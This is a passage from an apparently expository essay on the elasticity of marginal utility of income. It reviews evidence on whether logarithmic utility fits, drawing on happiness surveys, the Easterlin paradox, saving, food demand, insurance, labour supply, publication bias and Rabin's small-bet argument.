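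These ratings can test the logarithmic model if they rise in step with utility. In that case, log utility implies

rating = a + b ln y,

and average ratings will fall on a straight line when a researcher plots them against the logarithm of income. The slope b is the number of ladder points that go with one log unit. Other isoelastic curves bend on the same plot, flattening as income rises if η is above 1 and steepening if η is below 1.

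Oparina and colleagues fitted one log curve to everyone's answers, without adjusting for country or other factors, and got a slope of 0.57, or about 0.4 points per doubling of income. The curve closely matched the average ratings for the bottom three-quarters of incomes, up to about $11,500 a year after adjusting for prices and household size. Most people above that income rated their lives higher than the curve predicted. Taken at face value, this means η is below 1 at the top, so the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly there than the logarithm implies.

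A simpler explanation is that people in the top quarter of world incomes mostly live in rich countries and also benefit from those countries' hospitals and courts. When Oparina and colleagues compared people only with others in the same country and year, the slope was 0.37 in low-income countries, about 0.52 in middle-income countries and 0.45 in high-income countries. Dropping the richest and poorest 1% in each country made the slope somewhat steeper, as expected if the very richest were less happy than the log curve predicts, or the very poorest happier.

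These slopes imply that an extra dollar adds roughly 0.37/500 ladder points for a person on $500 in a poor country and 0.45/50,000 for a person on $50,000 in a rich one. The first number is about 82 times the second, where exact log utility would give 100. Random errors in reported income flatten the estimated slope, and poor households' incomes are hard to measure, so the true ratio may be higher.

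### Whether happiness levels off

Satiation is the point, if there is one, beyond which more income does not increase well-being. It would depart from the logarithmic model much more than a slightly different η would, because the marginal utility of money would fall to zero.

The best-known estimate of the income at which emotional well-being stops rising is $75,000 a year, from *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010). The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. People's ratings of their lives, on a ladder from 0 to 10, kept rising with log income. Those with more than $120,000 rated their lives 0.23 points higher than those with $90,000 to $120,000, who rated theirs 0.23 points higher than those with $60,000 to $90,000.

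Feelings followed a different pattern. Gallup asked whether people had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry, sadness or stress during much of the previous day, and whether they had smiled or laughed a lot. Richer groups reported better feelings, except that the top two groups were statistically indistinguishable. Kahneman and Deaton inferred that feelings stop improving somewhere in the third group from the top, and $75,000 is just the midpoint of that group's income range.

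Other researchers had claimed that countries reach satiation, usually at an average income between $8,000 and $25,000. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, traced many of these claims to graphs of happiness against income in dollars. A logarithmic curve looks almost flat on the right of such a graph, even though every doubling of income adds the same amount of happiness. Using Gallup data from 155 countries, they found that each one-unit rise in the log of national income went with a rise in ladder ratings of 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread) among countries below $15,000 a head and 0.67 among countries above it. Satiation would have made the slope flatter among the richer countries, but it was steeper.

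The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth re-examined how feelings vary with income, using better measurements, in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021). He collected about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, whose phones prompted them at random moments to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Average ratings rose in a nearly straight line with log income, with a slope of 0.109 standard deviations per log unit up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it.

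Killingsworth suspected that the yes-or-no questions had hidden any improvement at high incomes. In the studies that found a plateau, more than 70% of answers from even the poorest group had the highest possible score for positive feelings, as did well over 80% at higher incomes. In his own study, only 5.5% of answers were at the top of the scale. His participants were volunteers, however, and only 36% were men. He argued that an unrepresentative sample would be unlikely to produce such a straight line by chance.

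Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, to find out why their results differed. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they reanalysed the phone data by comparing people at the same happiness rank across income groups. Among the least happy 15%, happiness rose quickly with income up to $100,000 and then levelled off. At the 15th percentile, the slope fell from 1.90 points per log unit of income, on a 100-point scale, to 0.34, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the middle of the happiness range the slope stayed constant, and near the top it became steeper above $100,000.

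Killingsworth and colleagues concluded that the Gallup questions had measured unhappiness. They compared the questions to a memory test that can identify dementia but can't tell good memories from excellent ones, because nearly all healthy people pass it. They suggested that more income may relieve many miseries up to about $100,000 but do little for those that remain, such as bereavement or clinical depression.

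The straight line in Killingsworth's original study is therefore partly an average of two curves that bend in opposite directions. This supports log utility as a description of a group, but not that every member has η = 1. The percentiles also contain different people at each income, so they don't show how much happier one unhappy person would be if they became richer.

### Looking for a threshold at higher incomes

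Only 1.2% of the people in the phone study had household incomes above $500,000. Killingsworth later compared the same workers with two groups from earlier surveys, millionaires from several countries and people on the Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans. The two groups included about 2,200 people, according to the Star-Telegram. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where Killingsworth is a senior fellow, reported that life satisfaction averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale among low earners and close to 6 among the wealthiest. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people earning $70,000 to $80,000 was nearly three times the gap between those middle earners and low earners.

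A logarithmic curve can produce gaps of that size only if the rich have extremely high incomes. Suppose the low earners had $15,000 and the middle earners $75,000, five times as much. For the gap between the middle earners and the rich to be three times as large, the rich would need 5³, or 125, times $75,000, which is about $9.4 million a year. At a 5% return, that takes a fortune of nearly $190 million. Most millionaires have far less, so their ratings would suggest an η below 1.

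But the comparison across surveys is fragile. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues describe the earlier Forbes survey as a 1983 sample of 49 people, each worth more than $125 million, who were only somewhat happier than average earners from the same areas. The result is good evidence against a low ceiling on life satisfaction, but we can infer little from it about the exact shape of the curve. It also provides no direct evidence about feelings, because nobody asked the wealthy groups how they felt from moment to moment.

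Analyses of the phone data have reached conflicting results. Killingsworth and his colleagues chose in advance the income at which to look for a change of slope. Bennedsen (2023), in another paper titled *Income and emotional well-being*, tried each possible threshold and kept the one that left the smallest errors. That threshold was around $200,000, and the relationship between income and feelings was flat above it. Bennedsen warned that the method relied on other assumptions and called for more research before any firm conclusion.

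Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, examined one of those assumptions. Bennedsen had fitted separate lines below and above the $200,000 threshold without requiring them to meet, which left a pronounced gap between them. Taken literally, the two lines imply that a household crossing the threshold would suddenly become happier and then gain nothing from further raises. Derlin and colleagues refitted the data with a line that could bend at the threshold but not jump.

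| Where the line may bend | Slope below | Slope above | 95% range for the slope above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.08 to 0.15 |
| $200,000 | 0.116 | 0.090 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| $300,000 | 0.118 | 0.021 | −0.10 to 0.14 |
| $500,000 | 0.117 | −0.276 | −0.71 to 0.16 |

With this restriction, feelings kept improving above $200,000, and the best-fitting threshold moved to $500,000. Only about 400 people had incomes above that, all in a single category, so the negative slope in the last row is very uncertain. In every row, the slope below the threshold lies within the range for the slope above it. The data are therefore compatible with either a straight line throughout or a plateau starting at $300,000.

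Derlin and colleagues doubt that the true relationship between income and happiness has a single bend or jump. The surveys include too few people with incomes above $500,000 for refitting the data to settle what happens there. This uncertainty matters little for a charity comparing poor and middle incomes, but more for a tax on the very rich.

Reported feelings don't always improve with income. In *Higher income is associated with greater life satisfaction, and more stress*, Akkiraju and Rao used survey answers from 2.05 million American adults between 2008 and 2017. The share who reported stress fell as income rose to about $63,000, then increased at higher incomes. Richer people still rated their lives more highly, whether or not they had felt stressed the day before. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of American time-use surveys that found no relationship between income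 and daily happiness. Anyone who treats subjective well-being as utility must therefore decide whether to use life ratings or reported feelings, and which feelings, before estimating a curve.

### Happiness surveys that put η above 1

A straight line on a log plot implies η = 1, but the most widely used estimate from happiness surveys is higher. In *The Marginal Utility of Income*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) used four surveys that each compared people at one time and two that followed the same people over several years. The surveys covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They fitted an isoelastic curve to reported happiness in each survey. The estimates of η ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26, and were similar across subgroups of the population.

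This result is compatible with a good logarithmic fit because the two curves are very close over ordinary incomes. If raising income from $20,000 to $80,000, two doublings, adds 0.6 points to a rating, log utility assigns 0.3 points to each doubling, while η = 1.26 assigns 0.33 to the first and 0.27 to the second. The two curves therefore differ by less than 0.03 points at $40,000. Individual ratings in the Gallup poll have a standard deviation of 2.4, so a survey would need roughly 30,000 people at that income to detect the difference reliably.

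The same small difference in η becomes important over a hundredfold range of incomes. An extra dollar at an income of $500 has 100 times the weight of one at $50,000 if η = 1, 331 times if η = 1.26 and 479 times if η = 1.34. A charity can't determine which of these weights to use from a graph that seems to confirm log utility within one country.

*Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* also describes a relationship that flattens more than log utility does. A log unit of income has its largest effect on people's evaluation of their lives at about $665 a year, close to the global poverty line of the time, and the effect shrinks above that income but never reaches zero. In the isoelastic family, η would be below 1 for the very poorest people and above 1 for everyone else. Stevenson and Wolfers found the reverse when they compared countries, with a steeper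 slope among the rich. These studies do not consistently depart from the logarithm in the same way, which is a reason to treat it as a reasonable middle estimate and not as an exact law.

### From a rating to utility

All these estimates treat every step on the ladder as the same amount of utility. To see how much an uneven scale would matter, suppose each step is worth g times the step below it. Utility then changes in line with g raised to the power of the rating (with a minus sign in front if g is below 1). If ratings follow a + b ln y, and their spread around the average is the same at every income, then utility follows y^(b ln g), which means that

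η = 1 − b ln g.

If each step is worth 50% more than the last, the worldwide slope of 0.57 gives η = 0.77, and the weight on a dollar at $500 would be about 35. If each step is worth a third less than the last, the same slope gives η = 1.23, and the weight would be about 290.

These are drastic assumptions. If each step is worth 50% more than the last, the top step is worth 38 times the bottom one. Yet η changes by less than a quarter, because ratings shift by only a point or two over most of the income range, and steps that close together are fairly similar in value even on a badly uneven scale.

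*The Marginal Utility of Income* reports a direct check for this kind of error. Layard and his co-authors found some sign that higher steps are worth more, but correcting for it reduced their estimate only from 1.26 to 1.24. Stevenson and Wolfers admit that treating the steps as equal is ad hoc. But when they used statistical methods that rely only on the order of the answers, the resulting national averages had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the simple averages. Those methods make their own assumptions about how well-being is spread among people, so the agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove that the steps are equal.

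Another doubt comes from Kahneman and Deaton's own argument for using the logarithm, which extends Weber's law to income. Under Weber's law, people judge changes in brightness or loudness in proportion to the previous level. The law describes judgement, so if people think about their incomes in proportions when they choose a step on the ladder, their ratings could be logarithmic even if the benefits of money follow a different curve. Reports of momentary feelings are less open to this objection, since someone who answers "How do you feel right now?" has less reason to think about their pay.

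The wording of the ladder question may make the problem worse. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, cites evidence that the ladder question prompts people to think about power and wealth more than a life satisfaction question does. Ladder answers should then rise more steeply with income, but they don't always. Stevenson and Wolfers found a slope of 0.44 standard deviations per log unit of national income for life satisfaction and 0.33 for the ladder, although they had life satisfaction data for fewer countries.

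People may also use the same scale differently, so that one person's 7 is another's 8. These differences cancel out in large averages if they are unrelated to income, but not if richer people apply stricter standards. A rich person who compares their life with those of even richer friends may rate it a 7 when a poorer person would rate the same life an 8. The survey will then understate how much money improves lives.

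Killingsworth's data suggest that people differ in how much money matters to them, not only in how they use the scale. He asked participants how important money was to them. The slope of feelings against log income was 0.149 among those one standard deviation above the average and 0.035 among those one standard deviation below. If these slopes measure utility, a dollar is worth about four times as much to the first group as to the second at the same income.

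### How much income explains

Income explains only a small part of the differences between people's ratings. In the phone study, log income had a correlation of 0.17 with life satisfaction and 0.09 with feelings, so it explained about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction and less than 1% of the variation in feelings. The median person with a household income of $250,000 felt only about five points better, out of 100, than the median person with $15,000. Killingsworth and colleagues note that in the earlier Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much for feelings as having a headache. Income explained 14% of the variation in the worldwide poll, but that figure includes differences between countries.

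A weak correlation between income and happiness is consistent with the logarithmic model. The value of η depends on how the effect of money changes as people get richer, and that effect could be small at every income even if happiness rose exactly with the logarithm of income.

The size of the effect matters when comparing money with other goods. In the analysis by Oparina and colleagues, people with a health problem that kept them from normal activities rated their lives 0.50 points lower than otherwise similar people. One log unit of income corresponded to 0.40 points, so the health problem was equivalent to losing about 71% of one's income. Unemployment was equivalent to losing about two-thirds of one's income, in addition to the lost pay. These comparisons depend on the slope b, so an error in b would distort them even if η were exactly right.

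### Whether money causes the difference

Richer people might rate their lives more highly for reasons other than money. Cheerful people may find it easier to get well-paid jobs, and good health or an education can raise both income and happiness. Adjusting for these factors can understate the benefit of money, because money may improve health, and adjusting for health would remove that part of the benefit.

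Following the same people over time removes the influence of any trait that stays constant. Oparina and colleagues did this with long-running surveys in Britain, Australia and Germany, and the slope fell to between a quarter and a half of its size in comparisons between different people. Stable traits probably explain some of the drop. But a single year's income also includes temporary gains and reporting errors, and both weaken the measured effect of a change. Someone who spreads a bonus over many years will feel little difference in the year they receive it.

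Lotteries provide stronger evidence because chance decides who wins. Identical twins are also useful because they share their genes and usually their upbringing. Oparina and colleagues report that their unadjusted figure of about 0.4 points per doubling is very close to what Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found among Swedish lottery players in 2020 and what Ye, Zhang and Li found among Chinese identical twins in 2023. Donnelly and colleagues describe an older study that compared 137 people who had won about $200,000 on average with people who had won smaller amounts and people who had won nothing. The large winners felt more mental stress in the year they won, but had slightly better psychological well-being two years later.

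The Swedish and Chinese results make it hard to dismiss the whole association as a side effect of personality or background. They provide much less evidence about η, because agreement on the average effect of money doesn't show whether the tenth doubling has as much effect as the first, and neither study compared people living on $500 with people living on $50,000.

The American studies of whether happiness stops rising above some income also leave out the lowest incomes. Kahneman and Deaton discarded reported incomes below $500 a month as probable errors, and Killingsworth's main analysis excluded households with less than $10,000 a year. Only the worldwide polls include many people as poor as the recipients of charity.

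Killingsworth also examined how money might improve feelings. People's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74% of the association between income and feelings, and trouble paying bills accounted for 38%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. If control is the main benefit of money, cash and a service that costs the same may not do equal good, even for people with identical incomes. But this kind of analysis can't rule out that feeling good also makes people feel more in control.

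### Relative income and the Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, yet Americans as a whole had not become steadily happier as the country grew richer. The modern form of the Easterlin paradox is that happiness rises with income both within and between countries at any one time, but long-run growth in income is not significantly related to long-run growth in happiness.

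Easterlin's main explanation was that people judge their incomes against those of others. A simple version of the idea is

rating = a + b ln(own income) − c ln(average income of others).

If one person's income doubles, their rating rises by b ln 2. If everyone's income doubles, each rating rises by only (b − c) ln 2, which is zero when c equals b. A survey of one country at one time can provide an estimate of b but not c, because the average income is roughly the same for everyone surveyed. Using b to predict the benefit of raising everyone's income therefore overstates it. With b = 0.4 and c = 0.2, doubling one person's income adds 0.28 points to their rating, but doubling everyone's adds only 0.14 points to each rating.

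Comparison with others needn't change the relative value of a dollar in rich and poor places. If b and c are the same everywhere, giving everyone an extra dollar still adds 100 times as much happiness per person in a community where people live on $500 a year as in one where they live on $50,000. The ratio changes only if comparison has a stronger effect in one place than the other, so it matters whether the paradox also holds in poor countries.

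Oparina and colleagues estimated several slopes for each group of countries. They adjusted some of the estimates for five social conditions: healthy life expectancy, having people to rely on, freedom to make life choices, generosity and perceived corruption.

| Ladder points per log unit of income | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People in the same country and year | 0.37 | 0.45 |
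| Countries compared with each other | 0.63 | 1.20 |
| The same, adjusting for population and social conditions | 0.37 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Growth within countries over time, with the same adjustments | 1.09 | 0.27 (not significant) |

Higher national income goes with higher ratings among poor countries in every version of the comparison, but among rich countries the relationship becomes statistically insignificant after adjusting for social conditions such as health and personal freedom. Oparina and colleagues conclude that if growth raises well-being in rich countries, it does so mainly through these conditions rather than through household income. They can't tell whether growth produces these conditions or something else causes both. If growth pays for better hospitals, adjusting for life expectancy hides one of the benefits of growth.

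The last figure in the table is not significant, but its 95% range runs from about −0.6 to 1.1 points per log unit, which includes both no effect and an effect more than twice as large as the one between individuals. The evidence for rich countries is therefore too imprecise to test the log curve.

O'Connor, who worked with Easterlin, thinks even the result for poor countries is misleading. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so income and happiness can be strongly related from year to year but not over decades. The panel in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* covers only eleven years. O'Connor prefers to compare each country's long-run trends in income and happiness. Easterlin and O'Connor had earlier done this for up to 123 countries and found no significant relationship in either developed or less developed ones.

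Nigeria's income per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, but average life satisfaction fell. With a slope of 0.4 to 0.57, it would have risen by 0.6 to 0.9 points. Life satisfaction stagnated in India despite similarly fast growth, and rose only modestly in Brazil as income more than doubled.

O'Connor takes the weaker relationship in less developed countries as evidence against a logarithmic curve, because such a curve would be steeper in poor countries. That is true for growth measured in dollars, but for growth measured in percentages, as in the trend comparisons, log utility predicts the same slope in rich and poor countries. A slope near zero in both would count against the model.

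O'Connor also writes that even on the largest of these estimates, raising annual growth by one percentage point would take about 100 years to lift average happiness by one point. An extra 1% a year for a century multiplies income by about 2.7, which is one log unit, so the largest estimate is one point per log unit, nearly twice the worldwide slope between individuals. The logarithmic model also predicts that ordinary growth will raise ratings slowly, so the evidence for the paradox has to come from the estimates close to zero and from cases such as Nigeria.

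Other researchers reject the paradox altogether. Stevenson and Wolfers argue that well-being has risen with income over time as well as across countries. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, which followed 33 European countries, found that life satisfaction and everyday feelings both improved as a country's income rose. The study measured several emotions with graded questions, and it attributes the weak results for feelings in earlier research partly to cruder measures. It does not claim that growth caused the improvement.

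Comparison with others also does not easily explain why people in rich countries are so much happier than people in poor ones. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, average ratings would be similar everywhere. Easterlin answered that the countries of north-western Europe, which industrialised first, were also the first to introduce social safety nets, worker protections and policies to support employment. In his view, those policies made people happier and the wealth merely accompanied them. The estimates for rich countries fit this account and the view that growth paid for the policies equally well.

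Rising standards could also explain flat trends. If people expect more from life as their country develops, a 6 today may describe a better life than a 6 did thirty years ago, and utility could rise while ratings stay the same. Someone who defends growth in this way can no longer assume that a rating always stands for the same amount of utility. They can still compare neighbours, who probably share similar standards, but comparing a villager on $500 with an American on $50,000 becomes much harder to justify.

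O'Connor reports that average happiness rose over long periods in most of the countries in the trend data, so rising standards don't cancel out every improvement. Easterlin thought that people adapt less to changes in health and family life than to changes in income, and he credited full employment and safety nets with raising happiness.

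## Estimates from saving, spending and insurance

Economists have more often estimated η from what people do with their money than from happiness surveys, which depend on people using a rating scale evenly and in the same way as one another. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting and Social Discounting*, pooled 1,711 estimates, nearly all based on such behavior, from 158 American and British studies. The average, which gives more weight to the more precise studies, was 1.61, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 2.05 that excludes log utility (η = 1).

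The weight formula shows how much this matters for American households of average size, with the median household as the reference.

| Household | Income in 2021 | η = 1 (log) | η = 1.18 | η = 1.61 | η = 2.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | $44,250 | 1.77 | 1.96 | 2.51 | 3.23 |
| Median | $78,400 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75th percentile | $128,000 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 95th percentile | $272,000 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

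With an elasticity of 1.61, an extra dollar does about 5.5 times as much good for the household at the 25th percentile as for the one at the 75th. Under log utility it does 2.9 times as much. Acland and Greenberg checked the larger ratio by imagining that each household got an extra $100 a month. They estimated that the poorer household has $387 a month for food, about two-thirds of the cost of the cheapest adequate diet, and that the extra money would bring it to 83%. They thought it reasonable that this does five times as much good as whatever the richer household would buy. That may be right, but few people who accept a ratio of five on these grounds would have rejected a ratio of three.

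Under log utility, an extra dollar at $500 counts 100 times as much as one at $50,000. At η = 1.61 it counts about 1,660 times as much, with a 95% interval of about 230 to 12,600. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, and Acland and Greenberg warn that their average may not hold outside the United States and Britain.

### Consumption and interest rates

All but 20 of the 1,711 estimates come from the way people spread their consumption over time. Suppose a household consumes c₁ this year and c₂ next year, and earns interest at a rate r on its savings. Saving one more dollar costs it u′(c₁) now and brings 1 + r dollars next year, each worth βu′(c₂), where β is a number slightly below 1 that stands for impatience. If the household has planned well, it can't gain by moving another dollar in either direction, so

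u′(c₁) = β(1 + r) u′(c₂).

With isoelastic utility, u′(c) = c^(−η). Taking logarithms gives

ln(c₂/c₁) = (1/η) × [ln β + ln(1 + r)].

When the interest rate rises by one percentage point, consumption growth rises by about 1/η percentage points, which is one point under log utility (η = 1) and half a point at η = 2. A household with a high η dislikes years of low consumption so much that a higher interest rate does little to make it postpone consumption.

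Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, applied this equation to British quarterly data from 1975 to 2011. Consumption per head grew 0.63 percentage points faster when the interest rate after inflation was one percentage point higher. This implies an η of 1/0.63, or about 1.58, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.99.

The method assumes that people can borrow and save freely at the going rate, and that what they consumed last year doesn't change what they get from consuming this year. Someone who can't get a loan and has no savings spends what they earn. Their consumption doesn't respond to interest rates, so the formula gives an enormous η. Havránek, Horváth and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution*, found that consumption responds more to interest rates in rich countries, in countries where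 many people own shares, and among rich households and asset holders. Either η really falls as people get richer, in which case no single value is right, or poorer people are less able to act on interest rates.

Averaging the results is also a problem, because the studies estimate 1/η, and the average of several reciprocals isn't the reciprocal of the average. If two studies find responses of 0.2 and 1, the average response is 0.6, which implies η = 1.67. But the two values of η are 5 and 1, with an average of 3. Acland and Greenberg averaged the values of η, so a response slightly above zero enters their data as a very large positive number, and one slightly below zero as a very large negative number. Of their estimates from saving, 14% were negative and 26% were above 5. The interval from 1.18 to 2.05 shows how precisely they know the average of these estimates, not how closely the studies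 agree.

The average also varies by publication date, from 1.89 for studies published in the twentieth century to 1.11 for later ones. The 95% interval for the later group is roughly 0.7 to 1.5, which includes 1, the value for log utility. Acland and Greenberg still prefer 1.61, because no difference between groups of studies was statistically significant once they controlled for all the other differences together. But with estimates this noisy, even a large difference could easily fall short of significance. Readers who trust recent work more therefore have little reason in these data to reject log utility.

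Rich people may also save because they enjoy being wealthy. Ma and Toda (2026), in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*, study savers who get utility from consumption, with elasticity η, and from wealth itself, with a separate elasticity δ. If δ is below η, the consumption of the very rich grows only in proportion to wealth raised to the power δ/η. At η = 2 and δ = 1, a person with a hundred times the wealth consumes ten times as much. The marginal utility of wealth among the very rich then falls in inverse proportion to wealth, as Bernoulli supposed, even though η is 2.

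### Food and insurance

A method that the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch published in 1959 uses the demand for a single good, usually food. People buy food until another dollar spent on it brings as much utility as a dollar spent on anything else. If food becomes 1% dearer, the last mouthful has to bring 1% more utility to be worth buying, so they buy less. If their income rises by 1%, the marginal utility of money falls by η%, and they buy more food, as if its price had fallen by η%. Comparing the two responses gives

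η = κ(1 − wκ)/ε,

where κ is the percentage by which food purchases rise when income rises by 1%, ε is the percentage by which they fall when the price rises by 1% and buyers get compensation for the lost purchasing power, and w is the share of spending that goes on food.

In British data from 1964 to 2010, Groom and Maddison found κ = 0.39, ε = 0.11 and w = 0.15, which makes η about 3.5. Because the price response, ε, is small and in the denominator, a modest error in it changes η a lot. With ε = 0.2, η would be about 1.9. Their final estimate was 3.57 with a standard error of 2.19, which is too imprecise to rule out zero, and they conclude that the method isn't useful for Britain. The average across the 11 demand studies in Acland and Greenberg's pool was 1.21, also too imprecise to rule out logarithmic utility (η = 1).

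Frisch's formula works only if the utility of food doesn't depend on what else people consume. Groom and Maddison tested this condition and couldn't reject it, though earlier tests with the same model of demand usually rejected it. They also warn against treating a plausible result as reassurance, because for a category as broad as food, the formula tends to produce values between 1 and 3 even when the condition fails.

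The insurance method reverses Bernoulli's calculation for the merchant Caius. Bernoulli assumed a curve and worked out who should insure, whereas the economist George Szpiro, in 1986, inferred the curve from how much people insured. Let λ be the proportion by which premiums exceed claims. Someone with wealth W should insure an amount

I = W(1 − λ/η).

If premiums exceed claims by 20%, a person with log utility insures 80% of their wealth and a person with η = 2 insures 90%. National statistics don't record the amount insured, so Szpiro used total claims and assumed that a constant fraction q of insured wealth is lost each year. Claims then equal qW − (q/η)λW, where W is wealth and λ is the proportion by which premiums exceed claims. Dividing the first coefficient, q, by the second, q/η, gives η. For Britain, Groom and Maddison obtained 0.00595/0.00272, or 2.19.

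This calculation assumes that buyers know their chances of loss and choose their cover freely, but the law requires drivers to buy insurance regardless of their attitude to risk. The regression also uses only about ten data points. Its standard error of 0.24 understates the uncertainty in the result.

Groom and Maddison combined these results with a survey estimate and two estimates from British income tax.

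| Evidence | η | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Recent income tax schedules | 1.52 | 0.05 |
| Income tax since 1948 | 1.57 | 0.48 |
| Consumption and interest rates | 1.58 | 0.21 |
| Demand for food | 3.57 | 2.19 |
| Insurance | 2.19 | 0.24 |
| Life satisfaction | 1.32 | 0.17 |

The combined estimate is 1.53, with a 95% interval from 1.44 to 1.61. The first row provides about 85% of the weight. It is based on government decisions and relies on the assumption that governments meant every taxpayer to give up the same utility. Leaving that row out raises the estimate to 1.60 and widens the interval to 1.38–1.82, which still excludes 1, the value for logarithmic utility.

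Groom and Maddison also found that the six results were statistically compatible with a single η. They offered this as a reply to Atkinson and colleagues, whose survey respondents had given typical answers of 3 to 5 for risk, 2 to 3 for inequality between people and 8.8 for inequality over time. Some of that variation may well have arisen because the questions were hypothetical. But the evidence for a single η is weak, because if η were the same everywhere, differences as large as those in the table would arise only about one time in thirteen.

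### Hours of work and risks to life

The way working hours respond to wages also provides evidence about η. Someone who lives entirely on their earnings and can choose their hours will work until the utility of another hour's pay equals the burden of another hour's work. If the wage rises by 1%, each hour brings in 1% more money, but the person is also 1% richer, so each dollar is worth η% less to them. Under log utility, where η is 1, the two effects cancel and hours stay the same. If η is above 1, people work less when their wages rise.

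In *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, Chetty (2006) turned this reasoning into a formula that compares how working hours respond to wages and to unearned income. Using estimates from 33 studies, Chetty found an average η of about 1. For η to exceed 2, higher wages would have to reduce work more sharply than in any of those studies.

The calculation needs a correction because working can change what people need to buy. A commuter pays for petrol, for example, and someone at home all day may spend more on heating. Chetty used data on how consumption changes when people work more or less to put a limit on how large the correction could be. *Bounding risk aversion* (2026) proposes bounds that don't depend on this correction, based on choices among assets that pay out in different circumstances. Chetty's result is the best behavioural support for logarithmic utility, though it assumes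 that employees can set their own hours, and many can't.

Acland and Greenberg mention a much smaller upper bound on η, which the Harvard economist James Hammitt derived in 2017 from what people will pay for safety. Let u(y) be the utility of being alive with income y, compared with being dead. In a simple model, the amount a person will pay per unit of risk for a small reduction in the risk of death is u(y)/u′(y). When income rises by 1%, this amount rises by η% because an extra dollar is worth less, and by a little more because being alive is worth more. So η must be smaller than the total percentage increase, which studies put at about 0.6 on average.

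Taken literally, this result rules out both the logarithm and 1.61. Acland and Greenberg set it aside because the model ignores fear and other emotions about death. Their objection is fair, but they accept equally simple models of choice for insurance and saving, whose results are closer to what they expected.

### Results that go unpublished

A noisy study yields a statistically significant result only if its estimate happens to be large. If researchers and journals prefer significant results, the published estimates from noisy studies will tend to be too large. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, correct for this by examining how estimates grow with their standard errors and using that relationship to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

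An earlier version of *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025) collected 1,021 estimates of η for risk from 92 studies that measured it separately from η for saving. The estimates averaged 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance. After correction for bias, the average fell to about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The published version also finds that the bias raises estimates.

For saving, the bias works the other way, because researchers report 1/η. Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, examined 2,735 estimates and found that researchers too often discard negative and insignificant ones, which raises the average response by about 0.5 and makes η look too small. Elminejad and colleagues give Havranek's best corrected figure for the response as one-third, which implies η = 3. An extra dollar at $500 would then be worth a million times as much as one at $50,000.

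Acland and Greenberg think publication bias has had little effect on their average. More than half of their estimates from saving were statistically insignificant, so researchers were evidently willing to publish such results. They also calculated that it would take about 100 missing studies with an η of 4 to raise the average to the top of its interval. But the studies most likely to be missing are those that found almost no response to interest rates, and a response of 0.05 means an η of 20. Their test may therefore understate the problem.

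Elminejad and colleagues warn against counting the corrected value for risk in economics, which is exactly 1, as evidence for log utility. A person with log utility has η = 1 for time as well as for risk, and the evidence on saving suggests a value of about 3. Anyone who wants a single number for the value of money has to decide which behaviour it should be based on.

### Caution about small bets

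Some behaviour can't be explained by the falling value of an extra dollar. Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin showed that if the curvature of someone's utility made them refuse this bet however rich they were, they would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, no matter how large.

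The $110 gain must bring this person less utility than the $100 loss takes away. Each dollar of the gain is worth at least as much as a dollar at the top of the range, and each dollar of the loss is worth at most as much as a dollar at the bottom. So, for any wealth W,

110 × u′(W + 110) < 100 × u′(W − 100).

Marginal utility therefore falls by more than 9% over these $210, and again over each further $210. If the person became $21,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than 1/13,000 of its present value. No amount of money could add more utility than about $2,300 would if every dollar kept its present value. Rabin showed that such a person would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large, and nobody is that cautious.

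Someone with log utility accepts an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 if their wealth exceeds $1,100. A person with $300,000 would need an η of about 270 to refuse that bet, and would also refuse an even chance of losing $800 or winning any sum, however large. The average estimates from saving, food and work are far below 270.

The main rival explanation is loss aversion, which means that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand and give losses more weight. Elminejad and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that puts the weight of a loss at about twice that of an equal gain. The $100 loss then outweighs the $110 gain, whether a person is rich or poor. This explains the refusal without any fall in the marginal utility of wealth, so refusals of small bets can't be used to estimate how much more a dollar is worth at $500 than at $50,000. Loss aversion may also inflate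 the estimate from insurance, since people often insure against modest losses.

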